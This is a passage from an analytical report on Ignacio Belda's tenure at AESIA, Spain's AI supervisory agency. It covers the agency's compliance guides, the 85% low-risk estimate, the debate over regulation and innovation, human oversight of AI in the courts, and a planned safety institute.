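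According to the introductory guides, an update will follow once the EU approves the Digital Omnibus. HSF Kramer still described the revision as pending in June 2026, the month before the Omnibus came into force, and no revised edition appears to have followed. Most of the technical advice probably still holds, since the main change for high-risk systems was to the dates, but a small firm using the December 2025 texts needs to check the timetable elsewhere.

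### Questions from the public

AESIA also advised the public directly, through its channel for citizens' questions. Its initial plan had made such advice one of the agency's purposes, and the agency could give it without waiting for the Spanish AI bill.

The total of just over 500 enquiries by December 2025 would average six or seven a week if the channel had opened on Belda's first day, which is modest for a country of 49 million people but manageable for a small agency. AESIA has not published how many enquiries came from citizens and how many from companies, how many were complaints, or how long it took to answer.

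## What Belda said about AI's risks and benefits

The main source for Belda's views is a talk he gave at Carlos III University in Madrid in October 2024, four months after he took office. Two short texts followed: an introduction to a journal issue in 2025 and the MAPFRE interview of January 2026. These three sources are a small sample, since AESIA (2025) counted more than a hundred events it took part in during his first year alone.

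### Cheap intelligence

In *AI think... therefore AI am*, his introduction to an issue of the University of Valencia's science journal *Mètode*, Belda (2025) argues that technological revolutions happen when the marginal cost of an input to production (the cost of one more unit) falls to almost nothing. The steam engine made energy affordable, electricity and the combustion engine made it cheap to transport, and the internet made information cheap to send. AI, he argues, now adds intelligence to production at minimal cost. He does not say how this would affect jobs, although cheap AI competes most directly with people who are paid for intellectual work.

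García Mexía (2025), in *IA, Europa, España y el dilema regulación-innovación*, gives a similar account but adds that AI, as a general-purpose technology like electricity, sets off waves of secondary innovations as each sector adapts it to its own work. On this account, a low price is not enough, since a hospital with free access to a diagnostic model would gain little until it reorganised its work around the model.

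When Belda spoke, about 12.4% of Spanish companies with ten or more employees used AI, according to *Nuevos usos TIC en las empresas 2024* (2024) from INE, the national statistics office. The share had reached 21.1%, according to a May 2026 news report, apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT*.

### The 85% estimate

Belda estimated that about 85% of AI applications carry low or no risk, though in the interview with MAPFRE Global Risks he said only that "most" systems do. The 85% figure probably comes from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of applications to count as high-risk, and the upper estimate leaves 85% that do not.

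In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems for business use under the draft Act. It found 42% to be low-risk and 18% high-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. The low-risk share would be 82%, close to Belda's figure, if all the unclear cases turned out to be low-risk, but less than half his figure if none did. The final Act probably moved some of the unclear cases into the low-risk group, because it exempts certain systems that do only minor tasks in sensitive fields, such as sorting incoming documents by type.

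Even an accurate percentage would be a poor measure of harm. "Low risk" is a legal category, and the provider of a chatbot that gives dangerous health advice may have no duty to users under the Act except to tell them that it is a machine. Counting applications also gives a small office's spam filter the same weight as a credit-scoring system that a bank applies to a million customers.

### Regulation and innovation

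At Carlos III, Belda argued that regulation need not hinder innovation. He said that Spain must not miss the productivity gains from AI, and that companies fear bureaucracy more than fines. He argued that clear rules and help with compliance would remove that fear.

The claim about bureaucracy is plausible, at least for small firms. The Commission's impact assessment put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to have the system checked. That is at most about 9% of the system's value. But the Act also requires a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. In a 2021 study for the Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. For a firm with a turnover of €4 million, the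 maximum fine for breaching the high-risk requirements is €120,000. Such a firm could rationally worry more about the paperwork than about the fine, although an authority can also take its product off the market, which may cost far more than the paperwork or the fine.

These estimates predate the final Act, which lets the smallest firms use a simplified quality system. Makers of medical devices usually have a quality system already, so they would pay much less. Belda came from that industry, where regulation is routine. A software start-up with no experience of product law may see regulation differently.

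Belda wanted firms to have both help and clear rules, but while he was director Spain gave them only the help, through the sandbox and the guides. Funcas' *Europe's AI moment*, an account of a podcast conversation with Renda, quotes Renda calling the Act "a very difficult piece of legislation" that was still not fully implemented. Legislators spent six to seven years on it and had to rewrite whole sections as the technology changed. The appliedAI results suggest that many companies could not tell whether the high-risk duties applied to them, and advice on how to meet a duty is of limited use to a firm that does not know whether it has one. In June 2025 Belda told Bertuzzi that AESIA would be ready on schedule, which fits his argument, because a timetable that keeps moving makes it harder for firms to plan.

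García Mexía makes the strongest case against Belda's conclusion. He is a lawyer to the Spanish parliament and also directs digital law at HSF Kramer, a firm that advises companies on these rules. He accepts that AI carries very serious risks, but he partly blames Europe's regulatory model for its difficulty in catching up with the United States and China. Of the world's 100 largest technology companies, 61 are American, ten are Chinese and nine are from the EU. Over ten years, AI start-ups in the two leading countries raised more than $860 billion, over twice the total for all other countries.

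The gap is real, but the AI Act cannot have caused it, because the figures on start-ups end in December 2024, two months before the Act's first bans took effect. Earlier EU rules, especially on data protection, may have contributed. The American legal scholar Anu Bradford, who calls regulation versus innovation a false choice, puts more of the blame on Europe's shallow capital markets, fragmented digital market and harsh bankruptcy laws. Repealing the Act would not improve any of these.

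Bradford distinguishes three models of digital regulation, led by the state in China, by the market in the United States and by citizens' rights in Europe. Casanovas (2025), in *Sobre la falsa elección entre la regulación y la innovación*, uses this scheme but doubts that Europe is strong enough to impose its model on others. He points out that zeal for regulation does not always have good effects and that the EU's reaction to American tariffs exposed its weakness. Belda's introduction in *Mètode* does not give his position on this rivalry, but his job was to apply the European model.

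There is also an argument for regulating early, even if it slows some firms down. The position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) relies on the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to steer before its effects are known and hard to change once they are. For example, an employer that has sorted applicants with biased software for ten years has built its workforce and procedures around the results.

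The minister, Óscar López, went further than Belda, saying that regulation strengthens competitiveness, according to Digital Watch's *Spanish minister says AI regulation boosts competitiveness and trust*. He pointed to OpenAI's decision to open its first office in Spain, but this is weak evidence because the Act applies to OpenAI's sales in the EU wherever the company has its offices. The rise in AI use among Spanish firms is also weak evidence, because the high-risk duties had not begun. Belda's more modest claim that regulation *need not* be a barrier is easier to defend, but it depends on clarity that companies are still waiting for.

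### Must a human always decide?

Belda held that a human should always make the final decision, which is stricter than the AI Act. Article 14 requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems but does not require a person to make every decision. For example, an AI system might control the pressure in a city's water network and close a valve when it detects a burst pipe. Under Article 14, an operator must be able to step in. If the operator also had to approve each closure, the street might flood before the valve closed.

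The Act comes closest to Belda's principle in its rules on biometrics. If a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law can waive this for police and border work. The Act also bans police from using such systems live in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

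Data protection law goes further than Article 14 in one respect, by giving people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Casanovas cites the EU Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. The court held that the score itself can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily, so it is not enough for a bank employee to sign off on decisions that simply follow the score.

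In the MAPFRE interview Belda put it more mildly, saying that AESIA "always advocates for human supervision of AI", which matches the Act. He may have been speaking for the agency, so the milder wording does not prove that he had changed his mind.

At Carlos III, Belda gave the example of a pilot project in the courts, where his principle works best. *Inteligencia artificial, justicia y Estado de Derecho* (Perich Señé and Sánchez Pérez, 2026) describes a range of tools in the Spanish justice system, from document management to systems that help draft rulings. According to the Consejo General del Poder Judicial's *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), one drafting project is in the commercial courts, though it may not be the pilot Belda meant. Under the AI Act, systems that help judges interpret facts and law are high-risk, and the Act's preamble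 states that a human must make the final decision.

Spanish law has rules that put that statement into practice. Under a 2023 decree-law, an AI draft is not a ruling and has no effect until the competent authority validates it. Under an instruction that the judiciary council adopted on 28 January 2026, the system may produce a draft only when the judge wants one, and the judge must be free to change all of it. The judge must review the draft personally, completely and critically, and remains solely responsible for the result. Judges may use only tools that the justice administrations or the council provide, except that they may consult other tools for background study if they use only public information and never enter case data.

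A disciplinary case shows why the signature alone is a poor safeguard. In May 2026 apd.cat reported that the council had opened proceedings against a provincial-court magistrate for uploading a case file to ChatGPT, using it to draft a ruling and forgetting to delete the questions from the text. A human formally made the final decision, but if the report is right, nobody read the draft carefully. Article 14 is meant to make that kind of oversight possible, but Belda's principle, taken literally, does not guarantee it.

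The example also fell largely outside his agency's future powers. On 31 October 2024, the same month as his talk, the council asked the government to make it the supervisor of AI in the justice system, to protect judicial independence. The government agreed and wrote this into the Spanish AI bill.

### Risks he named and a safety institute

When MAPFRE's interviewer asked about the main risks, Belda listed the AI Act's four risk levels, from prohibited practices to minimal risk, and then turned to benefits. He said AI could help address the climate emergency, disinformation that threatens democracies, and growing inequality, but did not mention that it can also make all three worse. AESIA's initial plan warned more directly of inaccurate results that endanger people, bias that leads to discrimination, and the manipulation or polarisation of opinion. In his *Mètode* introduction, Belda did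 mention the persuasive power of language models and the ethical and regulatory questions it raises, when describing another author's article on the subject.

Neither text mentions losing control of advanced AI or the use of AI to build weapons of mass destruction. Belda may have raised these dangers in his many other appearances that are unaccounted for. His post gave him little occasion to do so, because the Act deals with them mainly through its rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, which the European Commission supervises. The subject was not new in Spain, however. A year before his appointment, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a group that works on global catastrophes, had published *Gestión de riesgos de la inteligencia artificial en España* (2023), a report on managing AI risks in the country.

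The second function listed in the agency's plan was to set up an AI safety institute, which would study the technical, systemic and ethical risks of AI with recognised Spanish experts and coordinate with similar institutes abroad. Several governments were creating such institutes at the time, and Britain's tested the leading companies' models for dangerous abilities. A Spanish institute could have done similar research without any power to regulate the models.

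It probably did not open while Belda was director. The agency's review of his first year, published in August 2025, does not mention it, and AESIA then had only about 30 staff. Spain was also not a founding member of the international network of safety institutes in November 2024, although the European Commission was.

In the MAPFRE interview, Belda instead described an "ideas laboratory" that would represent society as a whole and anticipate AI's impacts. The minister José Luis Escrivá had promised something similar in June 2024, according to press reports collected in the Universidade da Coruña's *Dossier prensa escrita e dixital CEDI* (2024). He announced a powerful think tank to analyse risks and decide where the limits should be, which he said would need broad consensus in society. Such a forum can debate whether schools should use emotion recognition, but it cannot find out whether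 a new model would help someone make a pathogen. A year and a half after Escrivá's announcement, Belda said the agency was still involved in creating the laboratory.
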